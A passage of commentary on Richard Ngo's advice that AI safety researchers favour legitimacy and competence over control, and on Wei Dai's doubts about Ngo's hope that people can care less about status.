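In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo advises people to favour legitimacy and competence over control, and to stop thinking that it is their job to guarantee a good outcome. He says nobody should think that way unless they are "literally the US President", and perhaps not even then. He suggests they instead contribute things that make success more likely if the rest of the world cooperates. He expects cooperation to become easier, because more people will worry about AI as it improves.

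This would change which projects look worthwhile. A researcher who feels she must save the world needs a plan that would be enough by itself, and she may see people with other plans as obstacles. If she only has to help, she can publish a useful test and let others get the credit for acting on it. She would also have less need to play down her plan's risks, because she would no longer think everything depended on that plan.

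Ngo bases this advice on his own observation of the field, and it has a drawback. If everyone contributes and nobody feels responsible for the whole, an urgent job may go undone. Competence is also hard to recognise. Some students, for example, gained status by claiming to know invented names. And an organisation can hold public consultations to look legitimate after it has decided what to do. It is useful to check whether the people it consulted changed anything that its leaders cared about.

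### Could people simply want status less?

Ngo hopes individuals can change too. In the 2025 exchange with Dai, he said that a lot of what he means by emotional health is finding ways to care less about status. Because he thinks fear drives much status-seeking, he has written a series of posts about replacing fear with other motives.

After reading or skimming the series, Dai doubted that this was possible. Ngo's only example seemed to be himself, and Dai asked whether other people could observe the change from outside. The question is reasonable because someone who feels free of vanity may just have stopped noticing it. Researchers could test Ngo's idea by offering a course based on it to a random half of a group of volunteers. Colleagues who didn't know who had taken the course could then report whether each volunteer had become quicker to admit mistakes.

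Dai also doubted that it would be wise for many people to care less about status, because he thinks caring about it is a major pillar of human morality and holds society together. Someone who doesn't mind what others think may tell a powerful founder that his plan is dangerous, but may also break promises without embarrassment. The experiments on competitive altruism, in which people gained status by being generous, give Dai's worry some support. Also, if only the most conscientious people lose interest in status, they may stop competing for influential jobs and leave those jobs to people who still want status.

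Ngo's suggestion is safer if it reduces people's fear of losing respect but leaves them some wish to earn it. A researcher who enjoys praise but isn't terrified of looking foolish could still publish the flaw in her own famous method. She could also try to change whose praise she wants, for example by working among the forty specialists who admire people for finding flaws. She might do best to join them early, because success seems to make people care more about respect, and moving could be harder once her ambitious plan has made her famous elsewhere.
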